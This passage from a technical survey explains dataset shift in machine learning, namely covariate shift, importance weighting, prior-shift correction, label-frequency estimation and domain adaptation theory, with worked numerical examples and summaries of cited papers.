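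A quadratic model fits all three points exactly, so weighting is unnecessary. It would even do some harm, because with a weight of zero at x = 2, every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1) has a weighted loss of zero. Only the discarded point shows that c = 1.

Storkey replies to Shimodaira that weighting amounts to using a simple model locally. The line y = x approximates the parabola well between 0 and 1, so a developer who wants predictions only there need not model the rest. Storkey considers the gain purely computational, because a good enough model of P(y|x) would have worked everywhere. That is true of the example but seems too strong in general, because developers also choose simple models when they have little data or noisy data, and a flexible model fitted to three noisy points may do worse than a line.

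Even a flexible model may be unable to represent the true function. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on the choice of one function, the kernel. As the data grow, the fitted curve approaches the best approximation to the truth within the family of curves the kernel allows. If that family contains the truth, all weightings lead to the same answer. If it doesn't, as when the curves are smooth but the true function has a sudden jump, the best approximation depends on the weights. Without weights, it is the best one for the training inputs, so weighting may still help. More flexible families come closer to the truth, so the choice of weights matters less.

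### What a shift costs a correct model

Shimodaira's result favouring unweighted fitting for correct models compared it only with other weightings. *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides (Tian, 2024), explains why unweighted fitting works at all, for models that predict probabilities. At each input, the true parameters have the lowest expected log loss, so they also have the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs. Fitting to the training distribution therefore targets the true parameters.

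Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the comparison to every possible algorithm. They studied unweighted maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable, and measured its excess risk, meaning its deployment loss beyond that of the true parameters. With n training examples the excess risk is at most of order

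Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly the labels depend on the parameters at typical training and deployment inputs, respectively. Ge and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across a neighbourhood of possible truths. The result puts no limit on the density ratio.

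The formula shows that an input shift can increase excess risk even when no method can do better than ordinary training. In linear regression with d inputs, suppose the training inputs are standard normal and the deployment inputs have a mean at distance a from the training mean and a standard deviation of s. The trace is a² + s²d. With ten inputs and no shift, it equals 10. If the mean moves by a distance of 10, the trace rises to 110, so the developer needs eleven times as much data for the same excess risk. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation halves, the trace falls to 2.5. The guarantee also requires a minimum sample size, which in this example grows from order d for a small shift to order d³ for a very large one.

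When the model is misspecified, unweighted fitting can approach the wrong answer however much data it has. Ge and colleagues give cases where this happens and weighted fitting approaches the right answer. They prove that weighting is the best possible method in some of these cases, though they constructed the cases for the purpose. Unweighted fitting can also be suboptimal when the model is correct, which, as they note, Ma and colleagues had proved for flexible kernel methods. For those methods, unweighted fitting is optimal if the density ratio is bounded. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite mean square, a weighted fit with the largest ratios capped is optimal. The rule that correct models need no weights is therefore safest for models with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data.

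### Inputs with no training examples

The weighted loss requires overlap, which means that every input that occurs in deployment must have positive probability in training. If an input does not, the developer has no examples of it to weight, like the lender that turned down every applicant of some type.

Suppose the deployment inputs in the quadratic example also include 3. The curves y = x² and y = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree at 0, 1 and 2, but at 3 the first gives 9 and the second gives 15. P(y|x) may well be the same in training and deployment, but the training data contain no information about its value at 3. A developer who knows that the true curve is quadratic can extrapolate safely, which is why Ge and colleagues need no condition on the density ratio. A developer who knows less about the family of curves has to guess, and a low training error is no evidence that the guess is right.

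### When a few weights dominate

Even with full overlap, weights can be too uneven to use. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, started from the observation that the method sometimes fails in practice. The weights average 1 over the training distribution, and their mean square is

d₂ = Σ P_deployment(x)² / P_training(x), summed over x,

so their variance is d₂ − 1. A common summary of the damage is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. For large samples it is roughly n/d₂. In the quadratic example it is 3²/4.5 = 2, because one of the three examples has no weight.

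For a finite set H of candidate models and a loss between 0 and 1, Cortes and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deployment loss exceeds the weighted training loss by no more than

2M(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 3n + √[2d₂(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where M is the largest possible weight. With a thousand candidates, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 4.5 percentage points if all weights equal 1. If d₂ is 25 and the largest weight is 100, it is about 29 points. The estimate is still unbiased, but a developer has only one sample, and in that sample it may be far off.

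If the inputs are normally distributed and the training standard deviation is less than about 71% of the deployment one, d₂ is infinite. Training inputs far from the centre are then rare but have very large weights, so a handful of them can determine the fitted model. Cortes and colleagues tested this on an artificial two-dimensional classification problem that the model family could not represent exactly. When the training spread was 0.75 of the deployment spread, weighted learning succeeded fairly quickly. When it was 0.3, the error was still close to 50%, about the same as random guessing, after 5,000 examples.

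The effective sample size falls further as more inputs shift. If one normally distributed input moves by half a standard deviation, which would look unremarkable on a plot of that input, d₂ is e^0.25, or about 1.28. For independent inputs these factors multiply. With ten such inputs, d₂ is about 12, which reduces ten thousand examples to an effective sample size of about 820. With forty, d₂ is about 22,000, more than the number of examples, and one example may carry most of the total weight.

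Many of the inputs may be unrelated to the label, and weighting for their shifts then adds variance without removing bias. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this added variance in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. Their method uses labelled training data to learn a small set of features that predict the label, estimates the weights from those features alone, and then fits the predictor. If only one of the ten shifted inputs is related to the label, ideal features would raise the effective sample size from 820 to about 7,800.

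Their theory also covers how hard it is to estimate the weights and the predictor. With n examples, their error bound shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+p)) for p original inputs and as n^(−β/(2β+d)) for d learned features, where β measures the smoothness of the functions being estimated. If β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data with twenty inputs and 8 times as much with two features, ignoring logarithmic factors. These rates assume the condition in Tasche's theorem, that the features lose nothing relevant to the label. Learned features may not meet this condition, and Jiao and colleagues include a separate bound for that case. In experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had higher mean accuracy than three versions that omitted one or more of its components.

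Another approach is to accept some bias and make the weights less extreme. Shimodaira proposed raising them to a power between 0, which gives ordinary training, and 1, which gives full weighting. Choosing the power is difficult, so *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) fits a model for each of several powers and averages them in proportions chosen from the data. The paper proves that, when the models are misspecified, this does as well in large samples as the best possible average of the same fits.

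Developers often cap the largest weights. In an artificial problem studied by Cortes and colleagues, capping the largest 1% made the results worse, apparently because those weights reflected a real difference between the distributions. Sorting the weights into groups and replacing each weight with its group's average worked better than using the full weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues found theoretically that a cap can speed up learning if the developer chooses its level well, which is compatible with the 1% cap making results worse.

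Sometimes a model trained without weights predicts best. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) compared weighted and unweighted versions of Bayesian additive regression trees, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees. The comparison used students' maths scores because the true deployment outcomes were available. The unweighted model had a root mean squared error of 51.5 points, lower than that of every weighted version, including those that used only the inputs most predictive of the score. Its prediction intervals contained 91% of the true scores, against 89% for the best weighted model. The study attributes these results to a moderate shift and a flexible model, which leave little bias for weights to remove. This is only one dataset, but the explanation agrees with the theory.

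### Weights in deep networks

Deep neural networks often have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether weighting the examples still matters in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the two. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test picture's label, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

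Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, unlike reducing their weight. These experiments weighted examples by class, as one would to correct for prior probability shift. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

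Weights based on inputs can also lose their effect during training. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. For an example at distance m from the boundary and a scale of s, the usual cross-entropy loss is about e^(−sm). A weight of 256 changes this to about e^(−(sm − 5.5)), and the 5.5 becomes negligible as s grows. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect where it lies, and a linear classifier reaches the boundary with the widest gap between classes, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory of this process in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

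Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the failure of importance weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. If the loss falls as 1/(sm), where s is the scale of the scores and m is an example's distance from the boundary, a weight of 256 has the same effect as moving the example 256 times closer to the boundary, and scaling up the scores does not remove that effect. In a theoretical setting with one rare class, they proved that the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight on balanced data. Their loss drove the error towards zero when they cubed the usual weights. In experiments with neural networks, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy.

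Stopping early also preserves some of the effect of weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the common digits from each other by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the two rare ones only at step 183. Weighted training made balanced progress on all four by step 70. This matters because many developers stop early. The language model in Byrd and Lipton's study is usually trained for three or four passes through the data, while its most heavily weighted versions took over 100 to settle. Other developers retrain only a network's last layer, where the numbers of parameters and examples are comparable. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses how to choose the weights for this case.

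It is less clear whether a large network needs the weights at all. Ge and colleagues suggest that large models are flexible enough to count as approximately correct, which would make ordinary training a good choice. But their theorem requires a large sample relative to the number of parameters, and a network that can fit every training example in many different ways does not meet its conditions. As with the curves that all pass through 0, 1 and 4, fitting the training data perfectly does not determine what such a network predicts elsewhere.

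Importance weights remain useful for evaluation even if they have no effect on training. A developer can estimate a finished model's deployment loss by computing the weighted loss on labelled examples held out from training, and can use this estimate to choose between models. The network has not fitted the held-out examples, so their weights still affect the result. However, the estimate still requires overlap between training and deployment inputs, and it is just as noisy when a few examples have most of the weight.

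## Changes in how common each label is

A model with the right P(y|x) needs no adjustment when only P(x) changes, but it becomes wrong under prior shift because P(y|x) depends on how common each label is. A developer who knows the new label frequencies can correct the error with a simple formula, without retraining the model.

### Correcting the odds

For two labels, Bayes' rule gives the odds

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)].

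Prior shift leaves the first ratio on the right unchanged and alters only the second, the prior odds. Therefore

deployment odds = training odds × (deployment prior odds / training prior odds).

Suppose half the guests at a banquet get food poisoning, and investigators ask every guest whether they feel nauseous. Of the ill guests, 90% say yes, as do 20% of the others. A guest who says yes has a probability of 0.45/0.55, or 81.8%, of being ill (odds of 4.5), and a guest who says no has a probability of 11.1%. At a second banquet, only 10% of guests get food poisoning, but the same percentages of ill and other guests say yes. The prior odds of illness drop from 1 to 1/9, so the odds for a guest who says yes drop from 4.5 to 0.5, a probability of 33.3%.

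This multiplication changes every prediction except those of exactly 0 or 1. With two labels, it never changes the order of the predictions, so a doctor with time for only twenty guests would pick the same twenty with or without it. The correction matters when somebody acts on the probability itself. Without it, a rule that treats everyone above 50% as ill is wrong for 19% of guests at the second banquet. The corrected probabilities are all below 50%, so the same rule treats nobody as ill and is wrong for 10%.

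With more than two labels, the developer multiplies each label's predicted probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The same calculation corrects for deliberate rebalancing of the training data, in which case the developer knows both frequencies.

### One set of answers, two explanations

Usually nobody knows the new frequencies. Suppose the investigators know only that 27% of guests at the second banquet said yes. If q is the share who are ill, prior shift implies

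0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27,

so q = (0.27 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.1.

Suppose instead that the numbers are the same but the question was whether the guest had eaten the oysters, and both banquets served the same bad batch. Fewer people ate the oysters at the second banquet, but the risk to each person who ate them was the same. This is covariate shift. P(y|x) stays the same, so the share of ill guests is 0.27 × 0.818 + 0.73 × 0.111 = 0.302.

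| | First banquet | Second, under prior shift | Second, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 55% | 27% | 27% |
| Ill | 50% | 10% | 30.2% |
| Ill, among those who said yes | 81.8% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| Ill, among those who said no | 11.1% | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| Said yes, among the ill | 90% | 90% | 73.1% |
| Said yes, among the others | 20% | 20% | 7.0% |

Both explanations fit the 27% exactly, so asking more guests the same question would not show which is right. Tasche notes that estimates made under the two assumptions tend to differ noticeably, and here one is three times the other. Choosing the wrong assumption does harm in either direction. For example, if the change is really covariate shift, "correcting" the predictions means declaring nobody ill, which is wrong for 30% of guests instead of 13%.

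Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prior shift. If fewer than 20% or more than 90% of guests had said yes, prior shift would be impossible, because no mixture of ill and healthy guests gives such a figure. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) propose a general version of this check in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The developer reweights the training examples to match the estimated label frequencies, then tests whether their inputs resemble the deployment inputs. If they don't, that is evidence against prior shift. Even if they do, the cause could be covariate shift, which can account for any change in P(x) as long as the inputs overlap.

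An outside figure for the base rate would help more. Suppose a health agency reported that 30.2% of guests at the second banquet were ill. Under prior shift, 41% would have said yes, but only 27% did. Applying the prior correction anyway would wrongly reduce the 81.8% to 66%.

Such figures exist in practice. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives the example of a country that has records of how common each subtype of a disease is, but has never measured the diagnostic markers that a model from another country needs as inputs. The paper's method adjusts the model's predictions until their average matches the known frequencies, without assuming any particular kind of shift. At the second banquet the old predictions already average 30.2%, so the method would not change them.

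The right adjustment depends on how the developer measures error. Adding a constant to every prediction is guaranteed to reduce the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), and multiplying and rescaling is guaranteed to reduce log loss, but each method can increase the other measure. Heiser and colleagues constructed a suitable adjustment for each loss of this type. The guarantees require exact label frequencies, though in their experiments approximate ones usually helped too.

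### Causal and anticausal prediction

Without an outside figure for how common each label is, choosing between covariate shift and prior shift requires knowing how the data arose. Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when the inputs cause the label, as when predicting illness from eating oysters, and anticausal when the label causes the inputs, as when predicting illness from nausea. They assume that the mechanism linking cause to effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause. Under that assumption, causal problems suggest covariate shift and anticausal problems suggest prior shift.

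Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed published results to test a related consequence of this assumption. If P(x) contains no information about P(y|x) in causal problems, extra unlabelled inputs should improve a model only in anticausal problems, or where inputs and label share a hidden cause. In regression, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets that they judged anticausal, and usually made little difference on nine that they judged causal. In classification, it did not significantly reduce the error on three causal datasets but did on several of the others. These results support the assumption only weakly, because they sorted the datasets subjectively and a lack of significant improvement on a few datasets is poor evidence that there was none. The test also compares P(x) with P(y|x) within a single distribution, so it doesn't show which of them changes between training and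 deployment.

The causal guide can mislead, for example when the mechanism itself changes. If the second banquet served fresh oysters, P(y|x) would be different even though oysters still cause the illness. Schölkopf and colleagues allow for this in anticausal problems, where a new P(x) may come from a change in either P(y) or P(x|y). Their ideas for telling the two apart, which they describe as rough, need strong assumptions about the noise.

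Lipton and colleagues point out that neither covariate shift nor prior shift strictly holds when an unobserved variable affects both x and y, although prior shift may still be a good approximation. For example, hearty eaters may take more oysters and also more of some other contaminated dish. If the second banquet has fewer hearty eaters, the risk among oyster eaters changes, and so does the share of ill guests who ate oysters. Many real datasets also include both causes and effects of the label. A medical record may list both smoking, which causes lung disease, and a cough, which the disease causes.

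The way people collect data can also determine which distribution changes, regardless of the causal direction. In a case-control study, researchers recruit fixed numbers of people with and without a disease. Suppose the investigators had picked 100 ill and 100 healthy guests from one banquet and asked them about oysters. Oysters cause the illness, but this sampling changes P(y) and leaves P(x|y) unchanged, so a model meant for all the guests needs the prior correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give case-control studies as an example of training data with the wrong label frequencies. It is therefore safer to check which step, including sampling, differs between training and deployment than to consider only the causal direction.

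### Estimating the new label frequencies

If prior shift is a reasonable assumption, several methods can estimate P(y) from unlabelled deployment inputs. They all require every label that occurs in deployment to also occur in training.

Storkey's approach is Bayesian. The developer puts a prior distribution over the possible values of P(y), updates it using the deployment inputs, and averages the predictions over what remains plausible. For the nausea question, the likelihood of k yeses among n guests is proportional to

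(0.2 + 0.7q)^k (0.8 − 0.7q)^(n−k).

If 27 of 100 guests say yes and every value of q was equally plausible beforehand, q has a 95% probability of lying between roughly 1% and 24%. With 2,700 of 10,000, the range narrows to about 9% to 11%. The method therefore shows how uncertain an estimate from a small sample is, but it needs an explicit model of P(x|y). Lipton and colleagues note that this may be infeasible when the input has many dimensions, as an X-ray image does.

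Saerens and colleagues avoid modelling P(x|y). Their method starts from the training frequencies and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every prediction using the current estimate of the label frequencies.
2. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate.

At the second banquet, the uncorrected predictions average 30.2%, which is the covariate-shift answer. Correcting the predictions with that figure and averaging them again gives 21.6%. Repeating this step with each new average gives 17.4%, then 15.0%, and the estimates eventually settle at 10%. This procedure is a form of expectation maximisation, a general way to find the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities May Significantly Improve Classification Accuracy* (Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker, 2001), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports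 that the procedure raised the classification rate by 5.8% when a simple model labelled maps from remote-sensing data.

The iterative method depends on the original model being calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the training cases it gives a probability of 30% have the label. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that temperature scaling, a common way of calibrating neural networks, does not fully achieve this. On a standard set of small photographs, the average predictions differed systematically from the true label frequencies even without any shift, so the iterative method would move away from the correct frequencies. They found the method hard to beat once the calibration also corrects this bias.

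The method of Lipton and colleagues works even with an uncalibrated model. It uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each label for cases of each true label. Prior shift survives any reduction of the inputs, including a reduction to the model's own prediction ŷ, so these rates stay the same in deployment:

P_deployment(ŷ) = Σ P_training(ŷ|y) P_deployment(y), summed over y.

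The developer measures the rates on held-out training data, counts the predictions in deployment, and solves for P_deployment(y). With two labels, the solution is

P_deployment(y=1) = (share predicted positive − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The banquet calculation is an example of this method, with the guest's answer as the prediction. Epidemiologists used versions of the method in the 1960s to correct for imperfect screening tests.

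Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of patients in August, matching the true rate in its training data, and 5% in January. They suspect the true January rate is higher than 5%, because the model was trained when pneumonia was rare. If the model catches 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients, which fits the August figures, the true January rate is about 8.3%.

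The method requires an invertible confusion matrix, which means that no label's pattern of predictions can be a mixture of the others'. With two labels, the true and false positive rates must differ, preferably by a wide margin, because the formula divides any sampling error by the difference. With 1,000 guests, the estimate's standard error is about 2 percentage points if the rates are 90% and 20%, but about 16 points if they are 55% and 45%.

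After estimating the new label frequencies, Lipton and colleagues retrain the model, weighting each example by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one. These weights can lose their effect when training large networks, so correcting the existing model's predicted odds may be more reliable. That correction requires calibrated probabilities, although estimating P(y) did not. Lipton and colleagues also warn that a correction can damage a model when no shift has happened, and suggest first testing whether the distribution of the model's predictions has changed.

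*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) compared six estimators on Amazon product reviews, where the label was whether the customer liked the product. Logistic regression models were trained on 5,000 reviews and used to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. When only that share changed, by about 50 percentage points, counting the model's predictions gave an average error of 17 points. The confusion-matrix method reduced the error to 9 points, and the iterative method reduced it to between 2 and 3. The confusion-matrix method made some very large errors when one label made up only 2% of the training examples. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the model's true and false positive rates differed by less than 5 points.

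### When P(x|y) changes too

All these estimates depend on P(x|y) staying fixed. Suppose the illness at the second banquet is milder and makes only 60% of ill guests nauseous. The 27% who say yes then imply that 17.5% are ill, but a developer who still uses the old 90% will get 10%. Tasche derived a correction for the general case. With two labels, it multiplies the odds by one more factor,

[P_deployment(x|y=1) / P_training(x|y=1)] / [P_deployment(x|y=0) / P_training(x|y=0)].

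Under prior shift this factor equals 1. Otherwise the developer needs deployment labels or further assumptions to find it.

González and colleagues trained models only on reviews of electronics and applied them to reviews of books, with half the reviews positive in both. The iterative method, which was the best one under prior shift, misestimated the share of positive reviews by an average of 20 points because it treated the difference in vocabulary as a difference in opinion. Averaging the uncorrected predictions, which is the right approach under covariate shift, gave an error of 6.5 points.

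The iterative method was more accurate than averaging under milder combinations of shifts. When the proportion of book reviews changed by 50 percentage points and the share of positive reviews rose from 50% to 75%, the iterative method's error was 2 to 3 points, while averaging's was about 11. Prior correction can therefore still be worthwhile when P(x|y) has changed somewhat, as long as P(y) has changed a lot.

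In another experiment, González and colleagues changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive reviews of books. This altered the mix of products among positive reviews but not among negative ones. The methods that correct for prior shift got worse, and the researchers conclude that the correction can become harmful. Counting and averaging did better than under pure prior shift, but only because two errors partly cancelled out. The researchers expect this kind of change to be common. For example, ecologists who monitor plankton often group many species into a few classes, and a class may grow because a single species has multiplied.

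One response, proposed in *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* (Alaíz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2011), is to model the hidden groups as unrecorded subclasses of each label and assume that only the subclass frequencies change. The paper's algorithm re-estimates these frequencies from unlabelled deployment inputs and adjusts the model's outputs without retraining. The assumed change is Storkey's mixture component shift within each label, so the method also works only if the inputs carry some information about the subclass.

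The problem is easier if the relevant groups are recorded. Tasche (2023), *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, analyses "sparse joint shift", an assumption that Chen and colleagues introduced. It allows the label and a few chosen features to change together, as long as the distribution of the other inputs stays the same among cases with the same label and the same values of those features. If the product category is the chosen feature, the developer can apply the confusion-matrix method separately to books and electronics and then combine the two estimates. But the developer has to pick the right features and needs enough data in every group.

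None of the six estimators could handle a change in the meaning of the label. González and colleagues simulated one by changing how many stars made a review positive. The reviews stayed the same, so P(x) did not change and the shift could not be detected from the unlabelled data.

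## What unlabelled deployment data cannot tell a learner

Unlabelled deployment inputs are a sample from P(x). They provide information about P(y|x) only under an assumption that connects it to P(x). If only P(y|x) changes, as with the new star threshold for positive reviews, the developer can't detect the change from the inputs, however many they collect. If P(x) changes, the inputs show that change but not whether P(y|x) has changed too, as at the second banquet.

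### A bound with one term out of reach

The best-known attempt to limit a model's deployment error without deployment labels comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every model h in a class H of two-label classifiers, and leaving out a term for sampling error, they proved that

R_deployment(h) ≤ R_training(h) + ½d + λ.

Here R is the share of wrong predictions, and d measures how different the two sets of inputs look to the models in H. Take any two models in the class and count how often they disagree, once on training inputs and once on deployment inputs. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of models produces. The last term is the lowest combined error that any single model achieves:

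λ = min [R_training(h′) + R_deployment(h′)], over all h′ in H.

The proof compares h with h\*, the model that achieves this minimum. In deployment, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in deployment than in training, and in training the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

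In the review example, suppose a model can infer the number of stars from a review's text without error. In training, four or five stars count as positive, and in deployment three stars do too. If 15% of reviews have three stars, a model with no training error is wrong about 15% of the deployment reviews. The reviews themselves are the same, so d is 0. Every model gets each three-star review wrong under one of the two rules, so λ is 15%. The bound is 0 + 0 + 15%, which equals the model's deployment error, but nobody could calculate it without knowing the new rule.

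A developer can estimate d by mixing equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the best such classifier is wrong a share e of the time, then

d = 2(1 − 2e).

The value of d ranges from 0, when the domain classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it is perfect. With a training error of 5% and a domain classifier that is wrong 45% of the time, the first two terms of the bound add up to 15%. The domain classifier must be flexible enough to represent any region where two models in H disagree. Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally infeasible, so developers use a good one instead, which makes the estimate of d too low.

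Estimating λ requires deployment labels, because λ includes a deployment error. Most results of this type have the same limitation. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of bounds and marks 16 of them as containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. In the first version of the bound, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues assumed that λ was small. They acknowledged that it can be large in constructed problems, but believed that this doesn't happen in realistic applications if the class of models is rich enough. Enlarging the class can only lower λ, but it can also only raise d, because a larger class contains more pairs of models that might disagree.

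### Why covariate shift is not enough

If d and λ are both small, ordinary training works, because the only other term in the bound is the training error. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether covariate shift could replace either condition. They allowed any algorithm and any number of labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs.

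| Assumptions | Do they guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Small d and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small d | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |

The middle row uses points numbered from 1 to 1,000 along a line. Training inputs fall only on odd numbers and all have the label 0, while deployment inputs fall only on even numbers. Each model is a threshold that predicts 1 below some number and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, which contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even ones, so d is close to zero.

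The even points could all have the label 0, like their neighbours, or all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no input occurs in both training and deployment, so a single rule can cover all the points. The training data and the unlabelled deployment inputs are also the same in both cases. Any prediction for an even point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so a model's deployment error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. Every algorithm therefore has, in at least one case, at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half the deployment inputs. These data also cannot determine λ, which is 0 in the first case and almost 1 in the second.

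The training and deployment inputs in the example don't overlap, but the example doesn't depend on that. Ben-David and colleagues point out that even if every missing point had a tiny probability in training, a sample of realistic size would almost never include it.

Even when training and deployment inputs overlap substantially, a learner may need an impractical number of examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner studied covariate shift in which each input is at least half as common in training as in deployment, and the learner knows a very simple class that contains a perfect model for deployment. In the worst case, the number of examples needed still grows with the number of possible inputs, N. To have a 90% chance of an error below 10%, a learner needs at least √(0.6N) examples, labelled and unlabelled combined. For black-and-white images of 28 by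 28 pixels, that number has 118 digits. The paper also shows that most of these examples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled deployment data provably help in this setting, although they cannot replace the assumptions.

Importance weighting has the same problem. In another example from the impossibility paper, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are labelled 1, except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which are labelled 0. All deployment inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training sets a threshold at 0.7 and predicts 1 below it and 0 above it. This is wrong for only 10% of training inputs, but it means predicting 0 for every deployment input. Weighted training uses only the examples above 0.9 and predicts 1. Under covariate shift, the weighted model is always right and the ordinary one always wrong. The reverse is true if the labels above 0.9 have flipped, and the developer has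 the same data in both cases.

These are worst cases. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that worst cases give too much weight to problems that are hard but rare. They assume covariate shift and average over a probability distribution of possible problems. The best learner then predicts whichever label is most probable given the data. If experience suggests a 90% chance that neighbouring points share a label, this learner gives the even points the label 0 and is wrong 10% of the time on average. Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty about the deployment labels as an entropy, and prove that it sets a lower limit on any learner's error. This measure of difficulty is more useful than the worst case if somebody can say how probable the different problems are, but the data do not reveal those probabilities.

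### Features that hide the environment

Developers can measure the training error and d, so they can search for features that make both small. In 2006 Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested this idea on software that labels words by part of speech. The training data were sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the deployment data were abstracts of biomedical papers.

| Features | Estimated d | Training loss | Deployment error |
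|---|---|---|---|
| Original word features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of them | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes each word feature by how often it occurs alongside "pivot" features that are common in both kinds of text. This representation made the two sources hard to tell apart but preserved the information needed for labelling. Random combinations of the original features also hid the source, but lost that information. With the original features, a classifier could identify the source about 95% of the time, which makes the bound nearly useless. The labelling model's actual error was only 25%, so a large d does not mean that a model will fail.

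*Domain-adversarial training* automates the search for such features. The method, introduced in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) and usually called DANN, uses a network with three parts:

1. A feature extractor turns each input x into features z.
2. A label predictor uses z to predict y, and learns from the labelled training examples.
3. A domain classifier uses z to predict whether an input came from training or deployment, and learns from both sets of inputs.

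During training, each part of a network receives a gradient, which indicates how to change its parameters to reduce the loss. DANN inserts a "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −1. The domain classifier therefore gets better at distinguishing training data from deployment data, while the feature extractor changes to make them harder to distinguish. The label predictor's gradient is not reversed, so the features must also stay useful for predicting training labels.

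DANN reduces the two measurable terms of the bound but does not control λ. The bound treats the features as fixed, but DANN changes them, and λ changes with them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes this objection and points out that the usual argument for the method ignores information that the features discard. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) state the trade-off in *Robust Domain Adaptation*: if one set of features allows only some of the classifiers that a richer set allows, its d is no larger and its λ is no smaller than the richer set's. Without deployment labels, nobody can confirm that the reduction in d outweighs the rise in λ.

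### Perfect alignment and total failure

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises as far as it can. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −1/2. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors on either set, so λ starts at 0.

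Now let the feature be z = x + 1 for training inputs and z = x − 1 for deployment inputs. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the label is 1 when z is above 1/2 in training and when z is below 1/2 in deployment. At every value of z, any classifier is right about one set and wrong about the other, so its error rates on the two sets add up to 1, and a classifier with no training error gets every deployment input wrong.

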